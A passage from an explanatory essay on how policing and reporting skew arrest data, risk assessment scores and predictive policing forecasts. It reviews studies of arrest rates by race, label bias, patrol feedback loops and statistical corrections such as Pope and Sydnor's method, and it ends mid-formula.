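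Surveys of drug use are a weaker check on arrests for selling than on arrests for possession, because they provide little information about who sells. People who buy or use drugs outdoors are also easier to catch than people who do so at home, even when police treat everyone alike. This explains part of the racial disparity in arrests, but it isn't a difference in offending, because the crime is the same in both places.

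### When police know about a violent crime

The survey comparisons use national shares, whereas Fogliato and colleagues (2021) followed individual violent crimes in NIBRS to see which led to an arrest. They used incidents from 2007 to 2016 in the 16 states that submitted all their crime data through NIBRS in 2014. They kept only incidents with one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white, which left about 3.5 million, most of them simple assaults. Because victims or witnesses often describe an offender whom police never catch, the data include the recorded race of many people who were never arrested.

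| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Police arrested white offenders more often for every offence. The differences were small for murder and rape, about two points on average within states. They were large for robbery and assault, where many critics of arrest data would expect police to arrest white offenders less often.

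Most of the gap in arrest rates between Black and white offenders comes from where the crimes took place. In Memphis, 89% of the offenders in simple assaults were Black, and 26% of the assaults led to an arrest. In the Nashville area, 57% of the offenders were Black, and 54% of the assaults led to an arrest. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But half of all the Tennessee assaults with a Black offender happened in Memphis, compared with 5% of those with a white offender, so Memphis lowered the Black arrest rate for the whole state. Detroit had the same effect in Michigan. No single city explained the gap in South Carolina, though police forces again tended to make fewer arrests per crime where a larger share of offenders were Black.

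Fogliato and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lower arrest rates in such places. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, a hypothesis known as benign neglect, or residents may be less willing to help police because past mistreatment has made them distrustful. The data do not show which matters more. The share of cases that police closed because a victim would not cooperate did not differ by race, which is weak evidence against the second explanation. But witnesses also stay silent, and the data do not cover them. Police forces also differ in how they record crimes, and some states require officers to make an arrest in domestic violence cases.

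The team then used regression to estimate how an offender's race related to the odds of arrest while holding other factors fixed, including the victim's age, race and sex, the weapon, the location and features of the police force. In their initial results, the odds of arrest were about 27% higher for white robbers than for comparable Black robbers, and 3% to 4% higher for white offenders in assaults. They found no significant difference for murder or rape.

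The researchers didn't trust these estimates, so they refitted the model on samples with a different mix of cases. If the model were right, the estimated effect of the offender's race would have stayed roughly the same, but it changed a great deal and sometimes reversed. When the victim was white, police were generally more likely to arrest a white offender than a Black one. When the victim was Black, this difference was smaller, and for rape and simple assault police were more likely to arrest a Black offender than a white one. The difference also varied with the offender's age and the racial mix of offenders in the area.

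The estimated effect of race on arrest can change sign depending on how many victims in the sample are white. Suppose, as a made-up example, that being white raises an offender's chance of arrest by 6 points when the victim is white and lowers it by 4 points when the victim is Black. A model with a single number for race gives roughly the average of these effects across the sample, which is +4 points if 80% of victims are white and −2 if 20% are. Neither sample contains an error, but the effect depends on the victim's race, so no single number can describe it. This is a reason to doubt the many older studies that reported only one.

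A study by Lantz and Wenger, which Fogliato and colleagues discuss, supports the same conclusion. Across all incidents, police were less likely to make an arrest when the offender was Black. But when Black and white people offended together, police were slightly more likely to arrest the Black offenders. Comparing people in the same incident holds the place, the victim and the police force constant, so the overall pattern probably partly reflects differences between incidents that the models left out. Police may solve fewer crimes in mainly Black areas and still be somewhat more likely to arrest a Black suspect than a white suspect in the same incident.

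The data also have limits. They leave out crimes that nobody reported, and some police forces may not submit incidents that ended without an arrest. Most Hispanic people are recorded as white, and some of the people arrested were innocent. The data cover only 16 states, not including New York, California or Texas, so they may not represent the whole country.

### Is an arrest for violence a sound measure?

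Some researchers accept arrests for violence as a measure of offending. The criminologists Allen Beck and Alfred Blumstein concluded in 2018 that such arrests come close to a racially unbiased measure of involvement in crime. Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp, who tested a federal risk assessment tool for racial bias, also treat them as a sound measure. In Fogliato and colleagues' summary of the case for this view, victims' descriptions roughly match arrests, police do not arrest Black violent offenders more readily overall, and officers have less discretion over serious assaults than over cannabis possession. The Criminal Justice Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, goes further and uses Beck's comparison for 2018 to reject claims of bias based only on comparing arrests with population shares.

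Others, including Ignacio Cofone and Warut Khern-am-nuai, deny that reliable data on offending exist at all. Fogliato and colleagues accept that the average chance of arrest for violence may be similar for Black and white offenders, but object that an average can hide large differences between places and offences. For example, someone who commits a simple assault in Nashville is about twice as likely to be arrested as someone who does so in Memphis.

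The two camps are partly answering different questions. Arrests seem a reasonable guide to Black and white people's relative involvement in serious violence nationally, because victims' descriptions of offenders lead to a similar answer and homicide deaths point in the same direction. The claim that no reliable evidence exists therefore goes too far for serious violence. But courts use risk scores to assess one person in one city, where the number of arrests depends heavily on the local police. Even if arrests match offending in national shares, an arrest may be more informative about some people than others, and CJLF's argument does not rule this out. For drug offences, arrest shares do not match other evidence of offending even nationally, and for property crime there is little independent evidence either way.

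### Where differences in offending come from

None of these measures explains why groups offend at different rates. In the 1990s Sampson and William Julius Wilson, another sociologist, argued that the same conditions produce violence in Black and white neighbourhoods, but that Black Americans are far more exposed to them. Segregation and the loss of industrial jobs concentrated poverty, unemployment and family disruption in Black city neighbourhoods to a degree rarely seen in white neighbourhoods. Residents there found it harder to work together to supervise young people and keep order, and violence rose.

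In their Chicago study, Sampson, Morenoff and Raudenbush found that neighbourhood conditions, whether participants' parents were married, and how long ago their families had immigrated statistically accounted for more than 60% of the Black–white gap in violence. Other things that vary with neighbourhood could explain some of the link between neighbourhood conditions and violence. The remaining gap is not evidence of an innate difference, since researchers never measure every relevant condition.

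Beck cites an earlier Bureau report, covering 2008 to 2012, that found no significant difference in violent victimisation rates between Black and white people at the same level of poverty. Because this finding concerns victims rather than offenders, it supports the social explanation only indirectly. Controlling for household income would probably not account for all the differences in social conditions, since people of colour tend to live in higher-crime neighbourhoods than white people with the same income, as Logan and Stults found.

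Segregation can affect both how often people offend and how often police catch them. In the 16-state data, police forces that dealt with larger shares of Black offenders had higher crime rates and made fewer arrests per crime. Disadvantage may thus raise offending while police neglect or residents' distrust of police means fewer offenders are arrested, so arrest records can understate a difference in offending that has social causes. The town shows this pattern in the version where 24% of East residents offended and police caught only a quarter of them.

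Crime rates also change too fast for inherited traits to determine them. According to the FBI, the American robbery rate fell by two-thirds between 2006 and 2025, and the murder rate fell from 6.6 per 100,000 in 2022 to 4.1 in 2025. These declines show how strongly circumstances affect how many people rob or kill, though they are changes over time and not differences between groups.

A group's rate is also very weak evidence about any one of its members. Tapp and Coen's figures for 2024 imply about 4 violent incidents with Black offenders per 100 Black residents aged 12 or over, and about 1.4 with white offenders per 100 white residents. These numbers would be higher if they accounted for incidents with several offenders and those in which victims could not identify the offender's race. Repeat offending reduces the number of different people involved. Research that Fogliato and colleagues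 cite found that a small group of offenders commits more than 100 crimes a year. After any reasonable adjustment, well over 90% of the people in each group committed no violent crime that year.

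## How policing and reporting enter a prediction

Suppose a man in East punches a neighbour. The neighbour may call the police. If he does, the officer may record a serious assault, a minor one or nothing. The police may then arrest the man, warn him or never find him. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* describes this process as a funnel, with every crime at the top and only those that end in a prison sentence at the bottom. Officers discover other crimes themselves while on patrol.

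An arrest can affect later predictions in several ways. It adds to the arrested man's count of past arrests, which raises his own future scores. If his record is in the data that designers use to build a tool, the arrest also labels him as someone who "reoffended", and the tool gives higher scores to people who resemble him. The incident also goes on the police's crime map, which may bring more patrols to his street. More patrols lead to more arrests, so a distortion in one part of the process can spread to the others.

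Crime maps depend not only on crime but also on access to ways of reporting it, trust in public institutions, the intensity of policing and how officials classify incidents, according to *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026). In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) describe earlier simulations by the anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham of how misrecorded crimes affect a forecast. Officers had to play down a large share of crimes before the forecasting model changed noticeably, but exaggerating about 10% was enough.

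The designer's choice of label also matters. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) discusses COMPAS, an American risk assessment tool, and attributes its bias to a human decision to treat rearrest as reoffending. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, expresses more confidence in studies of outcomes that depend less on police resources, such as failing to appear in court. Predicting failure to appear makes sense when a court wants to know who will appear, but it doesn't help a judge who wants to know who will commit a violent crime. The review's other example, breaking parole conditions, may have the same problem as arrest, since officers catch more violations when they supervise people more closely.

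### When more information makes a forecast worse

Designers of risk scores often include every variable they have, expecting extra data to improve the forecast or at worst do no harm. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that this reasoning can fail when a model is trained on arrests but meant to predict crimes. More data would still help if arrests differed from crimes only by random error. The problem is label bias, where the errors follow a pattern, for instance because police watch some places more closely than others.

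Suppose now that people can offend more than once, and take two people of the same age with three past arrests each. One lives in West, where police catch 30% of offences, and the other in East, where they catch 60%. The West resident has therefore probably committed about ten offences, and the East resident about five. Past offending only partly predicts future offending, so suppose we expect four offences next year from the West resident and three from the East resident.

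| | Past arrests | Likely past offences | Expected offences next year | Expected arrests next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West resident | 3 | 10 | 4 | 1.2 |
| East resident | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1.8 |

A tool that predicts arrests and uses both people's addresses will give the East resident the higher score. That ranking is correct for arrests but wrong for crimes. A tool without the addresses will give both people the same score, which is also wrong but at least doesn't reverse their order.

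Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this into a general condition. Let P be neighbourhood, coded so that a higher value means heavier policing, and let X be the other predictors, here age and past arrests. As before, Y is the label and T the target. Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. A designer should leave P out if

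Cov(P, Y | X) and Cov(P, T | X) have opposite signs.

The bar means "given X", so the comparison is between people alike in age and past arrests. In the example, the first covariance is positive because the East resident is expected to have more arrests, and the second is negative because the East resident is expected to commit fewer crimes. The proof measures accuracy by mean squared error and assumes that the prediction is linear in P. It also covers the case where P has no correlation with T given X.

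Leaving P out helps when the two covariances have opposite signs, but it can also help when they have the same sign. If the covariance with Y is positive, the paper's formula for the error implies that leaving P out helps whenever the covariance with T is less than half the covariance with Y. So using a neighbourhood as a predictor can make the forecast of crime worse even if the neighbourhood has somewhat more crime, provided that living there raises the chance of arrest by much more.

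A person's count of past arrests depends on both behaviour and policing. Statisticians call a variable with two causes a collider, and comparing people who have the same value of a collider can create an association between its causes. Among people with three arrests, those from heavily policed places have probably offended less than the others, even if offending rates are the same in every neighbourhood. If neighbourhood itself has a strong enough effect on crime, this association no longer determines whether living in a heavily policed place raises or lowers the predicted risk, and including neighbourhood improves the forecast.

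The researchers also tried the idea on 25,918 felony cases from a large American county between 2013 and 2019. They had real records of rearrest. Nobody knows which of these people committed new crimes, however, so the researchers simulated that part. They assumed that each person's chance of a new offence was

Pr(T) = logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + ½ × past arrests + ρP)

Here logit⁻¹ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and P is 1 if the arrest took place in a heavily policed district and 0 otherwise. People arrested in such districts are more likely to offend than others of the same age and record if ρ is positive, and less likely if it is negative. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests, the formula gives a 43% chance of offending if the arrest took place outside these districts. If it took place inside them, the chance is 31% when ρ is −0.5 and 55% when ρ is +0.5.

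Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models on real rearrests. One used age and past arrests, and the other also used the district. They then measured how often each model ranked a person who offended in the simulation above a person who did not. The model without the district did better when ρ was negative, and the model with it did better when ρ was sufficiently positive.

This result does not settle whether the county should use neighbourhood, because the answer depends on ρ, which nobody can observe. Arrest records, however many the county collects, give Cov(P, Y | X) but not Cov(P, T | X). A defender of neighbourhood data can claim that crime is more common in those districts even among people with the same record, and a critic can deny it, because the 25,918 cases are consistent with both positions. The researchers proved that a designer who adds neighbourhood is relying on a belief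 about unrecorded crime, even if the designer only checked the accuracy of arrest forecasts.

Outside evidence can make one belief more plausible. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study of Seattle, where police concentrated on certain areas and so arrested a larger share of the Black people who delivered drugs than of the white people who did. Another study measured speeding from mobile phone movements and found that the number of tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after accounting for how much people sped. Both studies concern offences that officers find by looking for them, so they are a poor guide to neighbourhood's role in predicting robbery.

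In medicine, researchers can sometimes measure the target. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic copy of American patient records to choose people for a programme of extra care. The label was future medical costs, and the target was serious illness, measured as having at least three chronic diseases in the following year. A model that used 128 facts about current health identified more of the seriously ill patients than a model that used 150 facts, the same 128 plus demographics and past costs. It also selected more Black patients, who tend to incur lower costs than equally sick white patients because they have less access to care. The study shows that adding information can make a model worse at predicting the target when the label is something else, but it doesn't show that this happens with neighbourhood and crime.

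Leaving a variable out discards information about policing that could help to interpret the arrest count. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) instead proposes a model that treats crime as an unseen quantity and specifies how crime and policing together produce arrests. In the example above, such a model would use the address to infer ten past offences for one person and five for the other. It can outperform a model that drops the variable, but only if the designer already has good information about how police make arrests. Where that information is weak, the paper recommends trying a range of assumptions and reporting how much the predictions change.

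### One arrest record, two meanings

The same argument can apply to race instead of neighbourhood. In Mayson's New Orleans example, three past arrests were a weaker sign of risk for a Black man than for a white one. Mayson concludes that a tool should be allowed to weigh past arrests differently for each race, and expects this to lower Black defendants' scores and make the tool more accurate.

There is some evidence that the same criminal record can mean different things for people of different races. Mayson cites the statistician Richard Berk and the tool developer Marie VanNostrand, who each found, in separate data sets, that past misdemeanour convictions predicted serious arrests less well for people of colour than for white people. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission found that past arrests predicted differently by race and replaced them with past convictions, which made its predictions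 somewhat less accurate.

But whether Mayson's remedy works depends on which outcome the tool predicts. Suppose the New Orleans police keep arresting Black men for trivial things, and a tool predicts *any* new arrest. If the tool can consider race, it will raise a Black man's score, because a Black man with three arrests is more likely to be arrested again than a white man with three. This repeats the mistake about the East resident, with race in place of the address, and could worsen the unfairness Mayson describes. The remedy is more promising for tools that predict *serious* arrests, the kind Berk and VanNostrand's finding concerned, because police have less discretion over them.

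*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* tries to estimate how much unequal enforcement affects scores. Its data come from Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, and cover 1992 to 2012. The researchers sampled 10,000 people with a record there and calculated the scores that four existing tools would give them. When they compared Black and white people of the same sex and similar age and arrest history, Black people's scores were slightly higher.

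However, people with similar arrest histories may have committed different numbers of crimes. The researchers therefore used their survey-based estimates for each group to simulate the crimes that had not led to an arrest. They assigned these crimes to people in the sample, giving more to those with more arrests for the same offence. Then they compared Black and white people again, matching them on all their crimes, real and simulated.

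| Tool | Black–white gap, matched on arrests | Black–white gap, matched on estimated crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument | 2.8 | 10.7 |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale (British) | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The gaps are percentages of each tool's range of scores. The first tool in the table uses a scale from 1 to 6, so its gap of 7.1% is about a third of a point. The gap grows because the tools count arrests. For example, a Black man with two arrests and three undetected drug offences would get a higher score than a white man with one arrest and four undetected drug offences, though each has committed five crimes.

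This is evidence that a check based only on arrests can miss a bias, but the size of the bias is uncertain. The surveys are national, and Harris County may differ. The figures in the table also depend on the assumption that people with an arrest record committed all the undetected crimes, and on a guess about how closely undetected crimes follow past arrests. The Black–white gap remained under other choices for both. For Hispanic people, the study found no comparable increase, and its estimates varied a good deal with the assumptions.

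The researchers also multiplied their estimate of Black people's chance of arrest by five, which doubled the gap for the first tool to 14.2%. They did not test a chance lower than their estimate. But in the 16-state police data, Black people who committed robberies and assaults were less likely to be arrested than white people who did, mainly because of where the crimes took place. If that were also true in Harris County, the gap for a tool that predicts violence could shrink or reverse.

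### How patrols produce their own evidence

Police also forecast where crime will happen, and use the forecasts to decide where to patrol. PredPol, a program that forces in Los Angeles and other American cities have used, needs only the times and places of recorded crimes. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its formula for the expected rate of crime in area r at time t:

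λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μᵣ is the area's ordinary rate, and the sum covers earlier crimes recorded there, each at time tᵢ. Each crime raises the forecast by an amount that depends on θ and fades at a speed set by ω, as aftershocks become rarer after an earthquake. The formula forecasts where police will *record* crime, and leaving out race does not correct records that patrols have already skewed. The company nonetheless says its program avoids the civil rights violations of other systems because it uses no data on race, according to The Markup (2021).

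The skew is probably greatest for crimes that police mostly discover on patrol, such as drug sales, and smaller for crimes that victims report, such as burglary.

Suppose that West and East have the same amount of crime and that police learn of it only through patrols. Each day, a computer randomly picks one district for one officer to visit, and each district's chance of being picked is proportional to its past recorded crimes. The records happen to start with 40 crimes in West and 60 in East.

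Over the next 100 days the officer visits West about 40 times and East about 60 times. Each visit has a 10% chance of turning up a crime, so the officer finds about 4 crimes in West and 6 in East. The records now show 44 and 66, and East's share is still 60%. The next 100 days will probably go the same way. Every round of patrols seems to confirm the forecast, although the districts are identical. If a fair coin toss had decided where the officer went each day, the officer would have found about as much crime in West as in East.

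Ensign and colleagues model this process as drawing coloured balls from an urn. They prove that when the districts have equal crime, East's share of patrols eventually settles at a value that depends on the starting records and on luck, so one can never tell from the data that the districts are the same.

When crime rates differ, patrols shift towards the district with more crime and go past the right share. Suppose each district starts with 100 recorded crimes, but a visit turns up a crime 10% of the time in West and 11% in East. If patrols should match crime, East should get 11/21 of them, or 52.4%. After 1,000 days the records show about 150 crimes in West and 155 in East, so East gets 50.8% of the patrols. After another 1,000 days it gets 51.4%. Its share keeps growing past 52.4%, and Ensign and colleagues prove that East eventually gets every patrol.

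The shift of patrols to East can take a very long time. By the same arithmetic, the records would have to contain more than three trillion crimes before East got 90% of the patrols. The loop runs much faster when the crime rates are further apart, or when the program discards old records so that recent discoveries count for more. The proof therefore shows which way the system moves, but a city needs a simulation with realistic numbers to learn how far it would move in a year.

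Reports from residents weaken the loop because residents can report a crime on days when no officer visits. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, and people in both districts report at the true rate, the formula Ensign and colleagues derive gives East 53.6% of the patrols in the long run, close to the right share of 52.4%.

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction: discarding discovered crimes in proportion to the time officers spend in each district. If officers spend 90% of their days in East, the program ignores 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in West. This works in their model because an officer who visits a district finds crime at its true rate. If officers in East search more people per visit, the correction does not remove that distortion. Ensign and colleagues accept that their solution may fail when reports and discoveries do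 not follow the true rates.

### Oakland's drug records

The best-known demonstration of the problem used drug crimes in Oakland, California. Kristian Lum and William Isaac, working for the human rights research group HRDAG, ran PredPol's published algorithm on the Oakland police's drug records, according to HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016). Police had recorded about 200 times more drug arrests in West Oakland and around International Boulevard than in other areas, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*. Lum and Isaac used a health survey and the census to estimate where drug users lived, then compared that estimate with the police records.

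Drug use was spread across the city, but the algorithm would have sent police almost exclusively to poorer, minority neighbourhoods. Ensign and colleagues used the same data to compare pairs of areas. Oakland's most heavily recorded area had 609 past incidents and a randomly chosen area had 7, a ratio of 87 to 1. By the health estimates, the first area had only 1.6 times as much daily drug use as the second. In a simulation based only on discovered crimes, the first area eventually received all the patrols, although a share proportional to drug use would have been 61%.

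These studies show only what could happen. The Markup points out that Lum and Isaac's study did not involve any predictions that police had used. Lum and Isaac also assumed that people commit drug crimes where they live, which is doubtful for drug sales. Most importantly, records of drug crime depend more on patrols than records of other crimes do. According to *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), most place-based systems use victims' reports to forecast burglary, robbery and similar crimes. The Oakland study is therefore strong evidence against forecasting from drug arrests, but much weaker evidence against forecasting from reported burglaries.

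### When victims do not report

Victims' reports also give a distorted picture of crime. Semsar and colleagues describe a study by Akpinar and others that simulated crimes across Bogotá, then removed some of them according to how often victims in each district report crime. Two forecasting models predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims seldom reported, regardless of the actual level of crime. The harm to residents in this case is a lack of protection.

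People do not always report less crime where disadvantaged people live, or when the offender belongs to a minority. In Beck's American figures for 2018, people seemed more likely to report a violent incident when the offender was Black. A police force therefore can't assume it knows the direction of the error in its own city. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* proposes comparing areas whose crime records have similar patterns, so that an auditor can see where reporting looks unusual. An unusual pattern is a reason to investigate, but the paper warns that it does not measure how much crime is missing from the records.

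### A simulation of Baltimore

Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, starting from real crime records. They compared PredPol with hot spots policing, the older practice of sending officers where crimes have recently clustered. One version used a month of records and another used a year. They ran each method in all eight combinations of 40 or 400 officers, reports from the public or none, and records of all crimes or only aggravated assaults. Each day, the simulated officers detected some of the real crimes near them, and the system used those crimes, plus any reported ones, to choose the next day's patrols.

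The team called a neighbourhood over-policed if its share of officers exceeded its share of crime. When PredPol used all crime records, eight of the ten neighbourhoods it most often over-policed were mainly white, including Canton and Mount Vernon. When the systems used only assault records, almost all the neighbourhoods they most often over-policed were mainly Black. The results also varied by method. With all crime records, only two of the six neighbourhoods that the one-month version most often over-policed were mainly white, as was only one of four for the one-year version.

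PredPol detected the most crime on average in seven of the eight settings. In five of the eight, it also had the smallest gap between the average shares of police that Black and white neighbourhoods received. But by several measures the inequalities it produced grew faster, so its advantage might not last beyond 300 days. The older methods also developed feedback loops, so a city that gives up its forecasting software and returns to hot spots policing may still have them.

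These results depend on treating Baltimore's records as a complete list of its crimes. If officers had already recorded too much crime in Black neighbourhoods, the simulation would count heavy patrols there as proportionate. Semsar and colleagues also assumed that crimes in every neighbourhood had a 40% chance of being reported, and ignored the possibility that patrols deter crime. Their results show that the direction of the bias can change with the algorithm and the records, even within one city, but not which Baltimore neighbourhoods really receive too many police.

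### Arrests in a field trial

Brantingham and colleagues measured arrests by race in a field experiment. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police received a daily map with twenty target areas, each 500 feet square. An algorithm had chosen the areas on some days and a police analyst on others. The officers got one map or the other at random and did not know which it was. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

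The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analysts' days, either across the divisions or inside the target areas. Total arrests in the divisions were no higher on the algorithm's days. Arrests inside the target areas were about twice as high on those days, but the algorithm had also picked places with more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third, at 8.5% on the algorithm's days compared with 14.9% on the analysts' days.

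The experiment is better evidence of what officers do with a forecast than a simulation is, but its scope is narrow. It compared an algorithm with human analysts, so if both sent officers to the wrong places, the racial mix of arrests could be the same for both. Brantingham and colleagues say that they cannot tell whether the arrests themselves were biased. They had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. They also did not examine whether patrols would become more concentrated over years of use, when a feedback loop would do the most damage. They add that pessimism may be justified if a system uses arrests or discretionary crimes instead of victims' reports.

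### Distortion in both directions

Records can overstate a group's offending for one crime and understate it for another. Suppose West and East each have 1,000 assaults and 1,000 drug offences a year. In West, victims report 60% of assaults, and police make an arrest in half of those cases. In East, people trust the police less and detectives have more cases, so victims report only 40% of assaults and police make an arrest in 40% of those. Patrols catch 5% of drug offences in West and 25% in East.

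| | Arrests for assault | Arrests for drug offences | All arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| East | 160 | 250 | 410 |

A tool that predicts any arrest will rate East residents about 17% riskier than West residents, while one that predicts arrests for assault will rate them about half as risky. Both are wrong, because the districts have the same amount of each crime. The errors also don't cancel out for individuals. Someone in East who uses drugs but never hits anyone gets too high a score, while someone there who commits assaults may have no record. If a court stopped counting drug arrests to remove the bias against East, its scores would understate the risk of assault there, and most of the victims of those assaults would probably live in East.

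## Statistical tests that try to split the correlation

One way to find out how much of a neighbourhood's predictive power comes from race is to run two regressions and compare them. Suppose that in a city with two equally large districts, a person's chance of arrest within a year is

Y = 0.05 + 0.10P + 0.08S

Here P is 1 for residents of East and 0 for residents of West, and S is 1 for members of group B and 0 for members of group A. Among people of the same group, living in East adds 10 percentage points to the chance of arrest. Within either district, belonging to group B adds 8 points. Group B makes up 75% of East and 25% of West, so the share of people with S = 1 is 0.5 higher when P = 1.

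An analyst who leaves race out of the regression gets a larger coefficient for neighbourhood:

0.10 + 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.14

When the regression leaves out race, living in East also serves as a clue that someone belongs to group B, which accounts for 4 of the 14 points. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, call this part the proxy effect. It corresponds to what Prince and Schwarcz mean by predicting through race. Economists have long known it as omitted-variable bias. The proxy effect is zero only if race does not predict the outcome once neighbourhood is known, or if neighbourhood does not correlate with race.

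The comparison separates prediction within racial groups from prediction between them. We can conclude that the remaining 0.10 reflects crime only if arrests record crime equally well in both districts. The table shows two cities with identical arrest rates, and therefore identical regressions.

| | Arrest rate | City 1: share who offend | City 1: offenders arrested | City 2: share who offend | City 2: offenders arrested |
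|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A in West | 5% | 25% | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| Group B in West | 13% | 25% | 52% | 26% | 50% |
| Group A in East | 15% | 25% | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| Group B in East | 23% | 25% | 92% | 46% | 50% |

In city 1 everyone is equally likely to offend, so the 0.10 comes entirely from policing. In city 2 the police catch half the offenders everywhere, so both the 0.10 and the 0.04 that stands in for race come from differences in offending. The regression therefore can't establish either a defender's claim that the 0.10 is legitimate or a critic's claim that the 0.04 is an error.

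Unmeasured variables cause a similar problem. If members of group B have lower incomes, and income predicts arrest, some of the 8 points attributed to race may be due to income. Adding income to both regressions would then change the proxy effect, even though nothing about the city had changed.

### Using race to remove its influence

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to remove the proxy effect without discarding the variable. The designer first estimates the regression with race included, which gives neighbourhood its coefficient of 0.10 instead of 0.14. When scoring people, the designer then enters the average value of S for everyone, here 0.5. The score becomes

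0.05 + 0.10P + 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.09 + 0.10P

Two people in the same district get the same score whatever their race, and the difference between districts no longer includes the 4 points.

| Method | Score in West | Score in East | Average score, group A | Average score, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race used as an input | 5% or 13% | 15% or 23% | 7.5% | 20.5% |
| Race left out | 7% | 21% | 10.5% | 17.5% |
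| Pope and Sydnor | 9% | 19% | 11.5% | 16.5% |

To remove the influence of race, the designer needs to know everyone's race in the first step, but not in the second. A designer who deletes race from the data at the start, which many people would consider fair, gets the result in the middle row.

A gap of 5 points remains because more of group B lives in East. Yang and Dobbie do not consider such a gap unwarranted, because it comes from a characteristic that predicts the outcome within each race. That position is reasonable in city 2, but in city 1 the remaining gap is entirely distortion, which the method fails to remove. Yang and Dobbie accept that their approach does not fix racial errors in the records or in the label, and they know of no systematic method that does.

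### New York's pretrial courts

Yang and Dobbie tried the method on 264,379 cases from New York City between 2008 and 2013, all involving Black or white men whom judges had released before trial. They predicted failure to appear in court, the only risk New York law allowed judges to consider when setting bail. The inputs resembled those of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool, and included age, current charge, past convictions and past failures to appear.

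Every input correlated with race, so dropping all correlated inputs would have left a designer with nothing to predict with. Dropping only some may not help much either. *Big Data and Discrimination*, which simulates mortgage lending, found that restricting an algorithm's inputs can have little effect on disparities and can even widen price gaps.

The proxy effects in New York were small. A drink- or drug-driving charge lowered the predicted chance of missing court by 7.2 percentage points in the model without race and 6.4 in the model with race. Ten extra years of age lowered it by 2.8 and 2.6 points, respectively. Yang and Dobbie then simulated releasing the half of defendants with the lowest scores under each model.

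| Model | Black share of those released | Released defendants who miss court |
|---|---|---|
| Race used as an input | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Race left out | 69.5% | 8.38% |
| Pope and Sydnor's method | 70.4% | 8.40% |
| Estimated on white defendants only | 70.3% | 8.42% |

Applied to the whole city, Pope and Sydnor's method would have led to the release of about 3,500 more Black defendants over the period than the model that left race out, with 76 more failures to appear. That is a good tradeoff, but the method closed only about a seventh of the gap between the Black share of defendants released under the race-blind model (69.5%) and the Black share of all defendants (76%). Most of the disparity therefore came from differences in age, charges and court records that also predicted missed appearances among people of the same race. If the city released 90% of defendants, the difference between the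 two models would almost disappear.

These results depend on released defendants being a fair guide to jailed ones, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come to court if released. If judges jailed people for reasons missing from the data, the estimated coefficients may be wrong for those people.

The last row of the table uses Yang and Dobbie's second proposal. The designer estimates the model on white defendants only and applies it to everyone, assuming that policing distorts white people's records less. This could reduce errors in the label, but it does not correct the records of the Black defendants whom the tool then scores, so the problem with arrest counts in Mayson's New Orleans example remains. The predictors may also work differently in each group. Among white defendants in New York, a property charge raised the chance of missing court by 2.6 points compared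 with the model's leftover category of charges, whereas in the model for both races a property charge lowered that chance by 1.3 points.

Pope and Sydnor's method has a related weakness. In its simple form, it assumes that each input changes the chance of arrest by the same amount for every race. If living in East raised that chance by 15 points for one group and 5 for the other, the method would add a single figure between the two for everyone who lives there.

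The legal scholar Talia Gillis raised a further objection about machine learning. Gillis used a lasso, a kind of regression that keeps only some of its inputs, and found that it kept race when trained on some samples of data and dropped it when trained on others. The correction therefore depends on which sample is used. Yang and Dobbie reply that a designer can remove the racial component from each input before giving it to the algorithm. This probably solves the selection problem. They admit that more work is needed on complex models, which can combine inputs in ways that correcting each one separately would miss.

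### Errors in the test itself

Auditors often lack data on outcomes, so they run the two regressions on a tool's scores or prices instead. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) shows that the usual calculation of statistical significance is wrong in this case. A pricing algorithm always quotes the same customer the same price, so points fall off the regression line because a straight line fits the algorithm badly, not because of random noise, as the standard formulas assume. Most risk assessment tools also give the same score for the same inputs, so the argument should apply to them too.

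The mistake is worst when an auditor compares coefficients, because both regressions use the same prices and their errors tend to move together. The variance of a difference between two estimates is

Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2Cov(a, b)

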